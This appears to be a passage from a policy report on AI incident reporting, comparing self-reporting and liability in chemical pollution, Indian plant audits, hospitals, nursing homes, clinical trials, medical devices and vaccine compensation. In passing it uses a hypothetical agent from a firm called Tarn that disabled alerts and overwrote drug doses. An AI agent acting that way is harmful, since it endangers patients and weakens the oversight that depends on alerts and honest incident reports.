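Pollution is one of the few areas where researchers have been able to compare what companies promised with what they did. In 1989 the main trade association of the US chemical industry created a programme called Responsible Care, after the industry's reputation had collapsed following a series of accidents, including the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

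The programme had several of the loopholes listed above. Companies chose their own pollution-reduction targets and assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production, and measured how much each company improved from year to year.

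Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. They may have joined because they had the most to learn, or because they wanted the respectability of membership. Either way, King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster.

The study may have missed some of the programme's benefits. Companies reported their own emissions, so if Responsible Care made members report more honestly, their progress would have looked slower than it was. If members taught their suppliers and customers to pollute less, non-members would have improved too, and comparing the two groups would not have captured that benefit. Accidents were too rare for the study to measure whether the programme prevented them.

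Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop took a more favourable view of Responsible Care, describing it as an attempt to change corporate culture, and reported that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000. A change of culture might take more than a few years to affect emissions. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by pointing out that it had since replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. Lenox agreed that the chemical industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, but attributed this mostly to public pressure and more efficient production.

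Responsible Care was voluntary, so the study is a better guide to AI developers' voluntary commitments than to a law with penalties. It suggests that a shared interest in the industry's reputation is not enough. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives each company a reason to let others make the effort. AI developers have the same incentive, since a disaster caused by one could lead to strict rules for all.

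In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked when companies keep promises to police themselves. They studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

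If the same is true of AI, frequent inspection would do more to make a developer follow its framework than a threat that forced it to adopt one. But the study was observational, so the facilities that regulators watched closely may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Clean air inspectors also had established standards to enforce, which AI inspectors mostly lack.

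### Changing who pays the auditor

Outside auditors can replace companies' assessments of their own compliance, but an auditor that the company chooses and pays may lose business by reporting bad news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the auditor no longer depends on the company.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. But plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements properly.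 The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

The experiment included 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each of two regions for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that was high enough to cover the work.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
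- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also arranged surprise measurements at some of the plants that had kept the old system. Under that system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a pollution reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than suspiciously clean ones. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

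The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think this happened because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, who could no longer conceal their pollution with false reports.

This is strong evidence that reporting can reduce harm without liability, since the plants cut their pollution without any victim having to sue. But the regulator was willing to punish violations once it had evidence of them, so the experiment does not show that honest reports would have worked without that threat. It also tested all four changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. An AI law that copied only the random assignment of auditors might achieve much less.

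AI would also be harder to audit than factory pollution. A technician can return to a chimney a few weeks later and compare a new reading with the old one. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so a regulator could not assume that the more reassuring one was biased. Repeat checks would work better for narrower claims, such as how often Tarn's agent switched off alerts in a specified test, provided the second auditor could use the same version of the agent. Assigning auditors at random would also require several capable auditors who did not depend on the developer for other business.

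## How much harm do hospitals and nursing homes leave out of their reports?

The researchers in Gujarat could count false pollution reports because technicians went back and measured the pollution again. Healthcare allows a similar check, because two organisations or departments often record the same event. A nurse who files no incident report has usually still recorded the patient's treatment in the medical notes. A nursing home may leave a resident's broken hip out of its official reports, but the hospital that treats the hip will still bill Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

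An event can go unreported for two reasons. In a *failure to recognise*, staff do not notice the event or do not think it is the kind they have to report. In a *failure to disclose*, they know they should report it but do not. Penalties for not reporting mainly reduce failures to disclose. If Tarn's staff thought a disabled alert was normal behaviour for an AI agent, a larger fine for concealing incidents would change little, unless it led Tarn to train them better.

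### Harm that staff did not count as harm

US hospitals that treat Medicare patients must track the harm their care causes. They rely heavily on incident reporting systems, in which nurses and doctors describe what went wrong. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) tested how much harm these systems miss. Its reviewers read the medical records of a sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008 and found that care had harmed 27% of them. They then asked the hospitals for any incident reports on the same events.

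According to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), all 189 hospitals surveyed had a reporting system, but staff had entered only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. Hospital administrators said staff had not considered about 62% of all the events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Federal rules required hospitals to track "adverse patient events" but did not define them.

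HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harm events, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. The hospitals had captured 94 of these (35%) and missed 49%. Advisory Board (2025), a healthcare research firm, notes that it was unclear whether they had captured the remaining 16%. The true share missed is therefore between 49% and 65%. The hospitals answered in 2023, five years after the events, which may explain some of the uncertainty.

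The two reviews did not count quite the same thing. The first looked at incident reporting systems, while the second also counted events that other surveillance systems had caught. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* lists reviews of medical records (54%) and real-time monitoring of patients (40%) as the most common sources of the 94 captured events. Some of the apparently large improvement since 2012 may therefore have come from hospitals searching for harm and depending less on someone choosing to file a report.

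Hospitals gave these reasons for the events they missed, as Advisory Board and TechTarget, a trade publication, report them:

| Hospital's explanation | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event to be harm | 46% |
| Staff could not tell the harm from the patient's illness | 20% |
| Recording such events was not standard practice | 16% (Advisory Board gives 18%) |
| The hospital's systems should have caught it | 8% |
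| The event occurred after the patient had left | 4% |

Most of these omissions happened because staff did not recognise the event as harm. They often treated known complications and side effects as part of normal care, which HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes to narrow definitions of harm. Federal agencies, states and accreditation bodies each had their own definitions, so a hospital could find one that excluded an event. An AI developer could similarly leave a disabled alert out of its reports by classifying it as a known limitation of the product.

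Hospitals gave these explanations to a federal investigator, and it is more comfortable to say that staff did not think an event counted than to admit that they kept quiet. But the reporting systems are internal, so a hospital gains little by hiding events from them, though an individual nurse or surgeon may fear blame. Hospitals were also no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, which is harder to explain, since one would expect staff to notice the worst harm most easily. Perhaps it is easy to attribute a very sick patient's death to the sickness.

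Some of the unreported events were not mistakes. Reviewers judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the harm in the 2018 sample. The rest included harm that could have occurred even with good treatment, which staff had less reason to see as an incident.

Hospitals also have to report some events to outside authorities, and failing to do so more clearly breaks the rules. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), reviewers compared the 94 captured events with federal and state requirements. They judged that 15 should have been reported and found that hospitals had reported 5. States required hospitals to report eight of the events, and hospitals had reported one. The other seven included two that contributed to patients' deaths and two that caused permanent harm. Reviewers attributed one of the deaths to a five-day delay in operating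 on dying intestinal tissue. Staff at that hospital could not confirm whether they had reported the event.

Even some of these omissions happened because staff did not recognise that an event was reportable. One hospital did not report an infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but reviewers found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission. Hospitals that did not routinely report such infections could lose 1% of their Medicare payments, but that penalty could not influence staff who thought the rule did not apply. The sample is very small, however, and HHS OIG counted an event as unreported if the hospital answered "don't know".

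The figure of 5 out of 15 overstates how much hospitals report, because it leaves out reportable events that hospitals never captured. If the uncaptured events were as likely to be reportable as the captured ones, about 42 of the 266 events would have required a report, and authorities received reports of 5, or 12%. This rough estimate is close to HHS OIG's earlier finding that, for patients discharged in 2008, hospitals reported 3 of 35 reportable events to states, or 9%.

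The critics can use these figures as evidence that self-reporting is badly incomplete. But patients could sue US hospitals for malpractice throughout this period, so the figures do not show that adding liability would make reporting complete.

### Falls that a nursing home could hardly miss

US nursing homes regularly fill in a standard assessment of each resident, which asks whether the resident has fallen and how serious any injury was. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, uses the answers to calculate each home's fall rates and publishes them on a website where families compare homes. The rate for long-stay residents also counts toward the home's overall rating of one to five stars. A home therefore looks worse when it reports a fall.

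*Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2019) compared nursing homes' assessments of their residents with Medicare claims from 2011 to 2015. It found 150,828 falls with major injury in the claims, according to the trade publication McKnight's, and nursing homes had reported only 57.5% of them.

*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (HHS OIG, 2025) reports a similar check for the year to June 2023. Investigators searched hospital bills for diagnosis codes that recorded both a fall and a serious injury. For patients whom a nursing home had discharged within a day of the hospital admission, they then checked the home's discharge assessment. Of the 42,236 falls they found, homes had left out 18,369, or 43%. The two studies used somewhat different records, but together they show no sign that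 reporting improved in about a decade. *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (HHS OIG, 2023) found that agencies that care for patients in their own homes left out 55% of serious falls.

Failure to recognise harm is a much weaker explanation for nursing homes' omissions than for hospitals'. CMS defines a major injury as a fracture, a dislocated joint or one of two kinds of head injury. The resident had just left for hospital, and the home had to complete a form that asked about falls. Some staff may not have known the diagnosis when they filled in the form, since a fracture may appear only on the hospital's X-ray. But CMS expects homes to correct the form when they learn more. A home can avoid learning more by not asking the hospital for the diagnosis, much as a developer can avoid finding a hazard by cancelling a test. HHS OIG did not determine why homes left the falls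 out.

It found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates left out the largest share of their falls. Homes with published rates of 2% or less had left out almost two-thirds of the falls that appeared in hospital bills, while those with rates of 5% or more had left out about a third. One large New York home with five stars and a published rate of 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, had reported 3 of its 13 serious falls.

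This pattern shows that the ratings mislead families, but it is weaker evidence that the ratings cause the omissions. A home that leaves out falls for any reason, including carelessness, will have a lower published rate. Other comparisons point in different directions:

- For-profit homes left out 45% of falls and government-owned homes 33%, which is what one would expect if homes were protecting their business.
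- Five-star homes left out 45% and one-star homes 43%, which is hardly a difference.
- Homes left out 27% of falls by long-stay residents and 54% of those by short-stay residents, although only the long-stay rate affects the stars.

The last comparison suggests that the star rating may not be the main cause of underreporting. UChicago Medicine's *Significant underreporting in safety data found on Nursing Home Compare website* shows the same difference in figures from the earlier study, in which homes reported 62.9% of falls among long-stay residents and 47.1% among short-stay residents. Staff probably know long-stay residents better and keep fuller records on them, which may outweigh any temptation to protect the rating.

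A comparison of two infections offers some support for the idea that ratings discourage reporting. CMS publishes nursing homes' rates of urinary tract infection but not of pneumonia. *Accuracy of infection reporting in US nursing home ratings* found that homes reported both poorly but reported pneumonia more often. The ratings may explain the difference, though the two illnesses may also differ in how easily staff diagnose and record them. Ratings probably discourage some reporting, but these studies can't show how much.

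Differences between states suggest that local practice also affects reporting. Homes in South Dakota left out 21% of serious falls and homes in Washington, DC, left out 64%, although they all used the same federal form and faced the same rating system. HHS OIG suspects that some states train staff or inspect homes better than others.

CMS has decided to stop relying only on what nursing homes report. In November 2025 it released specifications for a new fall measure that will use hospital bills as well as the homes' own assessments, according to HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026). It is also starting to audit a selection of homes' medical records. Neither change was enough for HHS OIG to close its two recommendations, which remained open in 2026. But the new measure should make omitting a fall less useful to a home, whatever its motive, because the hospital's bill can reveal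 the fall.

An AI regulator would find this remedy hard to copy. Hospitals record serious falls reliably because they want to be paid for treating them, but nobody has a similar reason to file a record each time an AI agent causes harm.

### A legal deadline that sponsors ignored

In clinical trials, neither confusion nor secrecy can explain much of the gap in reporting. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the main data. People disagreed for a decade about which trials the law covered, until a detailed rule settled the question. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

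DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked whether sponsors obeyed the rule. They downloaded the whole registry, which held 316,342 trials in September 2019, and applied the rule's criteria to each entry. They excluded trials with official permission to delay and trials whose status was doubtful, which left 4,209 with results due. Sponsors had posted 1,722 of these on time (40.9%), 964 late and 1,523 not at all. The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018.

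The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial. Fines for the 1,523 missing trials would have totalled over $15 million a day. But DeVito and colleagues saw no sign that regulators had taken any enforcement action, and they think this probably explains the poor compliance. Anyone with an internet connection could identify the offenders, so the chance of detection was close to 100%, but sponsors had little reason to fear detection when no punishment followed.

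Some sponsors complied and others did not, and weak enforcement does not explain the difference. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for drug and device companies as for universities and other non-industry sponsors outside the US government, after adjusting for other differences between the trials. This was despite companies having the most money at stake in the results, and so perhaps the most reason to hide them. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its trials on time. Organisations with staff who regularly handle such paperwork probably find it easier to meet a deadline. Once a trial was overdue, though, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, which is harder to explain by a lack of staff.

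The same law seems to have worked much better for one group of trials. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials that supported FDA approval of neuropsychiatric drugs. Sponsors had posted results for all 41 trials that the law covered, but for only 10 of the 101 that it did not. The law may also have reduced the hiding of unfavourable results. Among earlier trials without a positive result, 17 of 29 were either unpublished or published with a misleading interpretation, compared with 1 in 6 of the later ones.

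These are small numbers from a simple before-and-after comparison, and other things changed in those years. Sponsors seeking FDA approval for a drug also had good reason to keep the agency satisfied, even if it never fined anyone. Frontier developers do not need a licence to release a model in the United States, so an AI reporting law would have to create that pressure in some other way.

Even if everyone complied with the reporting law, most research would still be exempt. ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the law does not cover most of them, including early safety trials of drugs and studies that only observe patients.

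### When an incomplete count is enough

Defenders of incident reporting can reply that these systems exist to help people learn, which does not require a full count of harm events. HHS OIG accepted part of this argument in 2012, when it recommended a national list of harm events for hospital staff to use as a "learning tool", with no duty to report the listed events outside the hospital.

The reply is correct for faults that recur. Suppose staff report each incident independently with a probability of 14%, the rate from the 2012 review. If a faulty pump injures 20 patients, the hospital has a 95% chance of receiving at least one report about it. If the pump injures only two patients, the chance is 26%. A system that misses most incidents can therefore still detect common problems, but it is poor at detecting rare ones, which is a serious weakness if the rare ones are catastrophes.

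The calculation also assumes that reports go missing at random. If everyone on a ward believes that a certain injury is a normal complication, 20 injuries will produce no reports, and the hospital won't learn from them that the belief may be wrong. Hospitals in the 2025 review were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures, so their records had larger gaps in some areas than in others.

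Someone also has to study the reports that do arrive. In the 2012 review, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff had reported, and changed a policy after 5. In the later review, hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events on which HHS OIG had enough information. Congress tried in 2005 to spread the lessons from reports more widely by creating organisations to which hospitals could send reports under legal protection. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the scheme "has fallen short" of producing learning on a national scale.

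Outside inspection did little to correct this. In 2012, accreditors told HHS OIG that they looked at how hospitals used their information about harm but would not normally examine how the hospitals collected it. A hospital that captured very little could therefore satisfy them by using that information well. In 2025, HHS OIG recommended that CMS make inspectors prioritize the federal rule on tracking and preventing harm, but HHS OIG closed the recommendation in November although CMS had not carried it out.

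The learning defence does not apply to nursing-home ratings, because families use the fall rate to choose between homes, and a home that reports a third of its falls will look safer than an equally dangerous one that reports them all. It also does not apply to clinical trials, because a doctor who sees five favourable trials of a drug and never hears of five unfavourable ones will think better of the drug than the full evidence warrants. One honest report from Tarn could warn every hospital that used its pharmacy agent, but if Tarn reported fewer incidents than its competitors, a regulator would have no reason to conclude that its agent was safer.

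## What happened when medical regulation displaced lawsuits?

Patients could sue American hospitals throughout the years when those hospitals were failing to detect about half or more of the harm in their own wards. For certain medical devices and for routine vaccines, by contrast, US law has removed most of the right to sue the manufacturer. These two cases come closest to testing the strong form of the critics' argument, that regulation displaces liability and makes accountability worse. Someone hurt by a vaccine can still claim from a public fund, but someone hurt by an approved device often gets nothing.

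### Device makers and the 30-day deadline

A company that sells a medical device in the United States must tell the FDA when it learns that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause harm. It usually has 30 days to report after learning of the event. Most reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Hospitals must also report some events, and doctors and patients may do so, as *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains. But manufacturers send more than 95% of the reports, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, so the system relies almost entirely on companies reporting on themselves.

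In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) checked whether manufacturers had met the deadline for 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, they counted the days from when the manufacturer said it had learned of the event to when the report arrived.

| Time taken to report | Reports | Share |
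|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the press release for the study, gives a total of more than 1.2 million late reports, counting every report without a usable date as late. About 600,000 reports were late by the manufacturers' own dates, or 16% of those with usable dates. Two-thirds of these late reports were more than six months old when they arrived.

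Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Manufacturers were late with about 7% of death reports, 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. One would expect the opposite order if they had mainly been hiding their most damaging news. Everhart and colleagues could not tell why companies were late or whether the delays led to further injuries.

The study also could not detect the worst failures. It did not include events that a manufacturer never reported, and a manufacturer that lied about when it learned of an event would have appeared to report on time. An editorial published with the study argued that the FDA should look for injuries itself, using data from ordinary medical care, and treat MAUDE as a supplement.

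### Reports that the FDA kept to itself

For about two decades, the FDA kept some manufacturers' reports of injuries and malfunctions out of MAUDE, its public database. Under a programme called Alternative Summary Reporting, it let certain manufacturers send periodic summaries, which went into an internal database. Kaiser Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone there since 2016. According to MassDevice, a trade publication, one company's exemption let it put up to 347 deaths or 1,000 injuries into a single hidden filing.

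Surgical staplers were among the devices in the hidden database. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen one malfunction, surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. A surgeon who searched MAUDE for stapler incidents would have missed every one that manufacturers had reported only in summaries.

In May 2019 the FDA said it was ending the programme (Fronteras Desk, *FDA To End 'Hidden' Database Of Medical Malfunction Records*, 2019). The agency later published the old records, which covered 5.7 million incidents, according to Kaiser Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*.

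Manufacturers that used the programme were obeying the rules. The FDA had a sensible reason to want summaries, since its staff would spend time reading a thousand separate reports of one familiar fault and learn little. The secrecy did not stop the FDA from acting, but it kept the information from doctors who might have chosen another device and from patients who might have sued. Critics who blame poor reporting on dishonest companies overlook this kind of failure.

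The FDA's replacement, the Voluntary Summary Reporting Program, still allows summaries of malfunctions for 87% of device types but puts them in MAUDE. Patient advocates told Kaiser Health News (2019) that they feared the new summaries would be just as hard to count. A summary covering 156 injuries, for example, would look like a single report with a note attached.

### The Philips breathing machines

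Philips Respironics makes ventilators and CPAP machines, which blow air through a mask to keep a sleeping person's airway open. More than a decade ago the company packed foam into its machines to stop a rattling noise, according to PBS. Users then began to complain of black particles and dust inside the machines. MassDevice dates the first complaints about crumbling foam to 2010. In June 2021 Philips announced a recall that eventually covered about 5.5 million devices. The FDA put the recall in the category for defects that can cause serious injury or death.

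ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* found that, over 11 years, Philips had withheld more than 3,700 complaints about these machines from the FDA past the 30-day deadline, often for years. Their reporters had gone through more than 100,000 complaints in the FDA's MAUDE database, according to Fierce Biotech. ProPublica later counted at least 60,000 late complaints since 2010 from Philips and its sister companies, about many kinds of device. If a large share of those arrived before 2021, the FDA could have seen from its own database that the company routinely broke the rule.

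Reports rose sharply once the public knew about the foam. From April 2021 to late 2023 the FDA received 105,000 reports of problems, including 385 reports of deaths. A recall prompts people to report illnesses that may have had another cause, so these figures do not show that the foam killed 385 people. Philips says its tests suggest that the machines are unlikely to cause "appreciable harm", though ProPublica found that experts and some of the company's employees disagreed.

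The case is good evidence that a company can evade a reporting duty for a decade. It does little to show that the absence of liability was to blame, because the FDA had cleared the machines through a route that lets patients sue, and many did. In April 2024 Philips announced that it would pay $1.1 billion to settle American claims for personal injury and medical monitoring, without admitting fault. The settlement came 14 years after the first complaints, so a manager handling a complaint in 2012 could easily have thought such a bill unlikely. The threat of lawsuits may even have discouraged Philips from reporting. But the settlement provided money for injured users, which a fine for late reporting would not have.

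### Approved devices and the right to sue

New medical devices reach the American market by two main routes. The riskiest usually need *premarket approval*, which requires the manufacturer to give the FDA evidence that the device is safe and effective. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court that the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application. The lighter route, known as 510(k) clearance, mainly requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. When the Supreme Court considered this route in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the FDA's review took about 20 hours on average.

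Lora Lohr sued Medtronic under state law after her pacemaker failed. The company argued that a 1976 federal law on medical devices barred her claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Supreme Court let them proceed, partly because the pacemaker had gone through a lighter review, in which the FDA checked only that it resembled an older one and did not require a particular design. The Second Circuit noted in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2006) that *Lohr* left open whether the federal law would bar claims about devices with premarket approval.

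The Supreme Court answered that question two years later in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008). Charles Riegel was having a blocked artery widened when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2008). He sued under New York law, claiming that Medtronic had designed and labelled the catheter negligently. But the FDA had approved both the design and the label, and Medtronic had to follow both. The justices ruled against Riegel by eight votes to one. A jury that found the design negligent would in effect have added a state requirement to the federal one, which the 1976 law forbids.

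The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists negligence, strict liability and breach of implied warranty among the claims that premarket approval can block. Approval blocks these claims only where they would impose duties "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A patient can therefore still sue a manufacturer for breaking a federal requirement if state law imposes the same duty. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that Congress had not meant to take away injured patients' lawsuits.

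The Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* also described why governments had started to regulate devices. A contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield, introduced in 1970, caused serious infections and several deaths, and thousands of lawsuits followed. According to the opinion, many people thought this showed "the inability of the common-law tort system to manage the risks" of such devices. Because the lawsuits came too late for women who had already fallen ill, the episode is a strong reason to review a device before anyone uses it, but a weaker reason to ban lawsuits afterwards.

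### Can the two rulings show whether lawsuits make devices safer?

*Riegel* and *Lohr* together created what looks like an experiment. One agency oversees devices with and without premarket approval and requires manufacturers to report injuries from both, but patients can bring most claims only over devices without it. If liability matters, devices with premarket approval should have become more dangerous than the others, or their manufacturers less careful.

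Everhart and colleagues found that, among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk class of device, which contains most of those with premarket approval, and 6.9% for the lowest-risk class. This seems to fit the idea that manufacturers report later when they are less exposed to lawsuits, but the classes differ in many other ways. Faults in complicated devices take longer to investigate, and a few manufacturers with very large numbers of late reports could produce most of the difference.

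Comparing injuries has the same problem. The FDA gives its strictest pre-sale review to the devices most likely to kill people, so those devices would probably cause more serious injuries even if *Riegel* had changed nothing. The stricter review should also make them safer. A simple comparison would mix the effects of the greater danger, the stricter review and the missing lawsuits.

A better study would follow approved devices before and after 2008 and use devices cleared by the lighter route as a control. The change in liability was not sudden, though, because the appeals court had already ruled against Riegel in 2006. The researchers would also need an injury count that did not depend on reports from manufacturers, because the loss of liability could change how much they report.

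Suppose that approved devices injure 1,000 patients a year and manufacturers report half of those injuries. After the ruling, the devices become slightly more dangerous and injure 1,100. If manufacturers no longer fear lawsuits and report 60% of injuries, the FDA receives 660 reports instead of 500, a 32% increase when injuries rose by only 10%. If manufacturers become careless about paperwork and report only 40%, the FDA receives 440 reports, and the devices appear to have become safer.

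The contrast between the rulings is therefore weak evidence on whether lawsuits make devices safer. It is better evidence of what American law has required before protecting a manufacturer from most claims. The manufacturer's specific product had to go through a long federal review, and a quick comparison with an older product was not enough. This requirement is a useful benchmark for the proposed AI safe harbours, some of which would protect a developer that had published a framework.

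### The vaccine scheme

In the late 1970s and 1980s, fears about vaccine injuries, partly caused by sensational television programmes, led to many lawsuits against American doctors and vaccine makers. Some manufacturers left the market and the rest raised their prices. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) describes how the program works.

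The injured person files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims, where an official called a special master decides it much as a judge would. The federal government, not the manufacturer, defends the claim. An official table lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine and the period in which the first symptom of each must appear. If the petitioner's injury matches the table, the special master usually presumes that the vaccine caused it. For any other injury, the petitioner has to prove causation, but not that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

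A person who wants more than $1,000 from a manufacturer must go through this process before suing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026). Someone who rejects the outcome can sue in an ordinary court, but can bring few claims. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer is not liable for the unavoidable side effects of a properly made vaccine with proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court interpreted this as barring every claim that a safer design would have prevented a side effect.

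By September 2025 the scheme had received 28,673 petitions, decided 25,026 of them (48% in the petitioner's favour) and paid out $4.89 billion. It found fewer than two injuries eligible for compensation per million vaccine doses distributed between 2006 and 2024.

The scheme has several things that a bare reporting duty lacks:

- Money for the injured. A tax on every dose goes into a trust fund, which held $4.66 billion in September 2025.
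- Claims without proof of fault, and for injuries on the table, usually without proof of causation either.
- A decision-maker who is independent of the manufacturer, with a right of appeal to the courts.
- Legal help. The scheme usually pays the petitioner's lawyer even if the claim fails.
- Review before sale. The scheme covers only vaccines that the FDA has approved.
- Safety information from people other than the manufacturer.
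- Legal protection that a dishonest manufacturer can lose. The law presumes that a manufacturer's warnings were adequate if it complied with FDA rules, but the U.S. Code removes that presumption if the manufacturer wrongfully withheld safety information, or if there is clear and convincing evidence that it was careless despite complying.

Vaccines differ most clearly from the Philips machines in that regulators get safety information from outside the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can report suspected reactions to the government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and researchers use other systems to check whether the reactions are more common than chance would produce. According to KSL's *RFK Jr. tasks researchers with studying vaccine injuries*, vaccine scientist Peter Hotez told CNN that during the pandemic these systems detected heart inflammation in about 1 in 20,000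 young men who received mRNA vaccines and blood clots in about 1 in 500,000 people who received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. A regulator that relied on a manufacturer's complaint files might never have noticed such rare reactions.

The scheme is better at paying victims than at rewarding safety. The tax depends on which diseases a vaccine prevents, so a manufacturer whose vaccine injures ten people in a million pays no more per dose than one whose vaccine injures one in a million. The pressure to make vaccines safer comes mainly from the FDA, surveillance and doctors who can choose a competitor's product. The low rate of successful claims suggests that this pressure works well enough, though it doesn't show whether lawsuits would have made vaccines safer still.

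The scheme therefore shows that displacing lawsuits need not make accountability worse. It does not support replacing liability with reporting alone, since reporting is only one of its parts. Some parts would also be hard to copy for AI. Officials can write a table of the injuries that a rubella vaccine is known to cause and how soon they should appear, but they could not have included the Tarn agent's overwriting of drug doses in such a table before it happened.

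### Legal protection with a weaker scheme

Congress protected another group of manufacturers in 2005 and gave injured people much less in return. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act covers vaccines, drugs and other products used in a declared health emergency. Injured people apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which KFF also describes. Health department staff decide claims without judges or hearings. The programme does not pay for lawyers, has no tax-funded trust and allows no court appeal. Most people who use it cannot later sue the manufacturer.

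COVID-19 vaccines fall under this programme. By March 2026 it had received 10,981 claims about them, decided 6,827 and found 95 eligible for compensation, or 1.4% of those decided. Since 2010 it has paid 81 claims for all products, totalling just over $13 million, with most payments below $10,000.

The two success rates are not directly comparable, because the emergency programme has no table of injuries for COVID-19 vaccines and requires stronger evidence. Heavy publicity may also have attracted more claims for illnesses that the vaccines did not cause. Still, the quality of what replaces lawsuits matters. Both laws took away lawsuits and promised compensation, but only the 1986 Act provided a dedicated fund and an independent forum.

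### Criticisms and changes in 2025 and 2026

Even supporters of the 1986 scheme accept that it has become slow. The average number of petitions rose from 466 a year in the decade to 2014 to 1,238 a year between 2015 and 2025, but the law still allows only eight special masters, so the number of new cases for each rose from about 58 a year to about 155. The law also caps payments for a death, and for pain and suffering, at $250,000. Inflation has cut the value of that sum by more than half since 1988.

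The share of decided petitions that succeeded rose from 28% in the decade to 2015 to 77% in the decade after. In 2017 the government added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections to the vaccine injury table, so the rise does not mean that vaccines became more dangerous. More than half of claims now concern the injection site, according to UA.News' *US prepares payments to doctors for help with vaccine side effects*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*.

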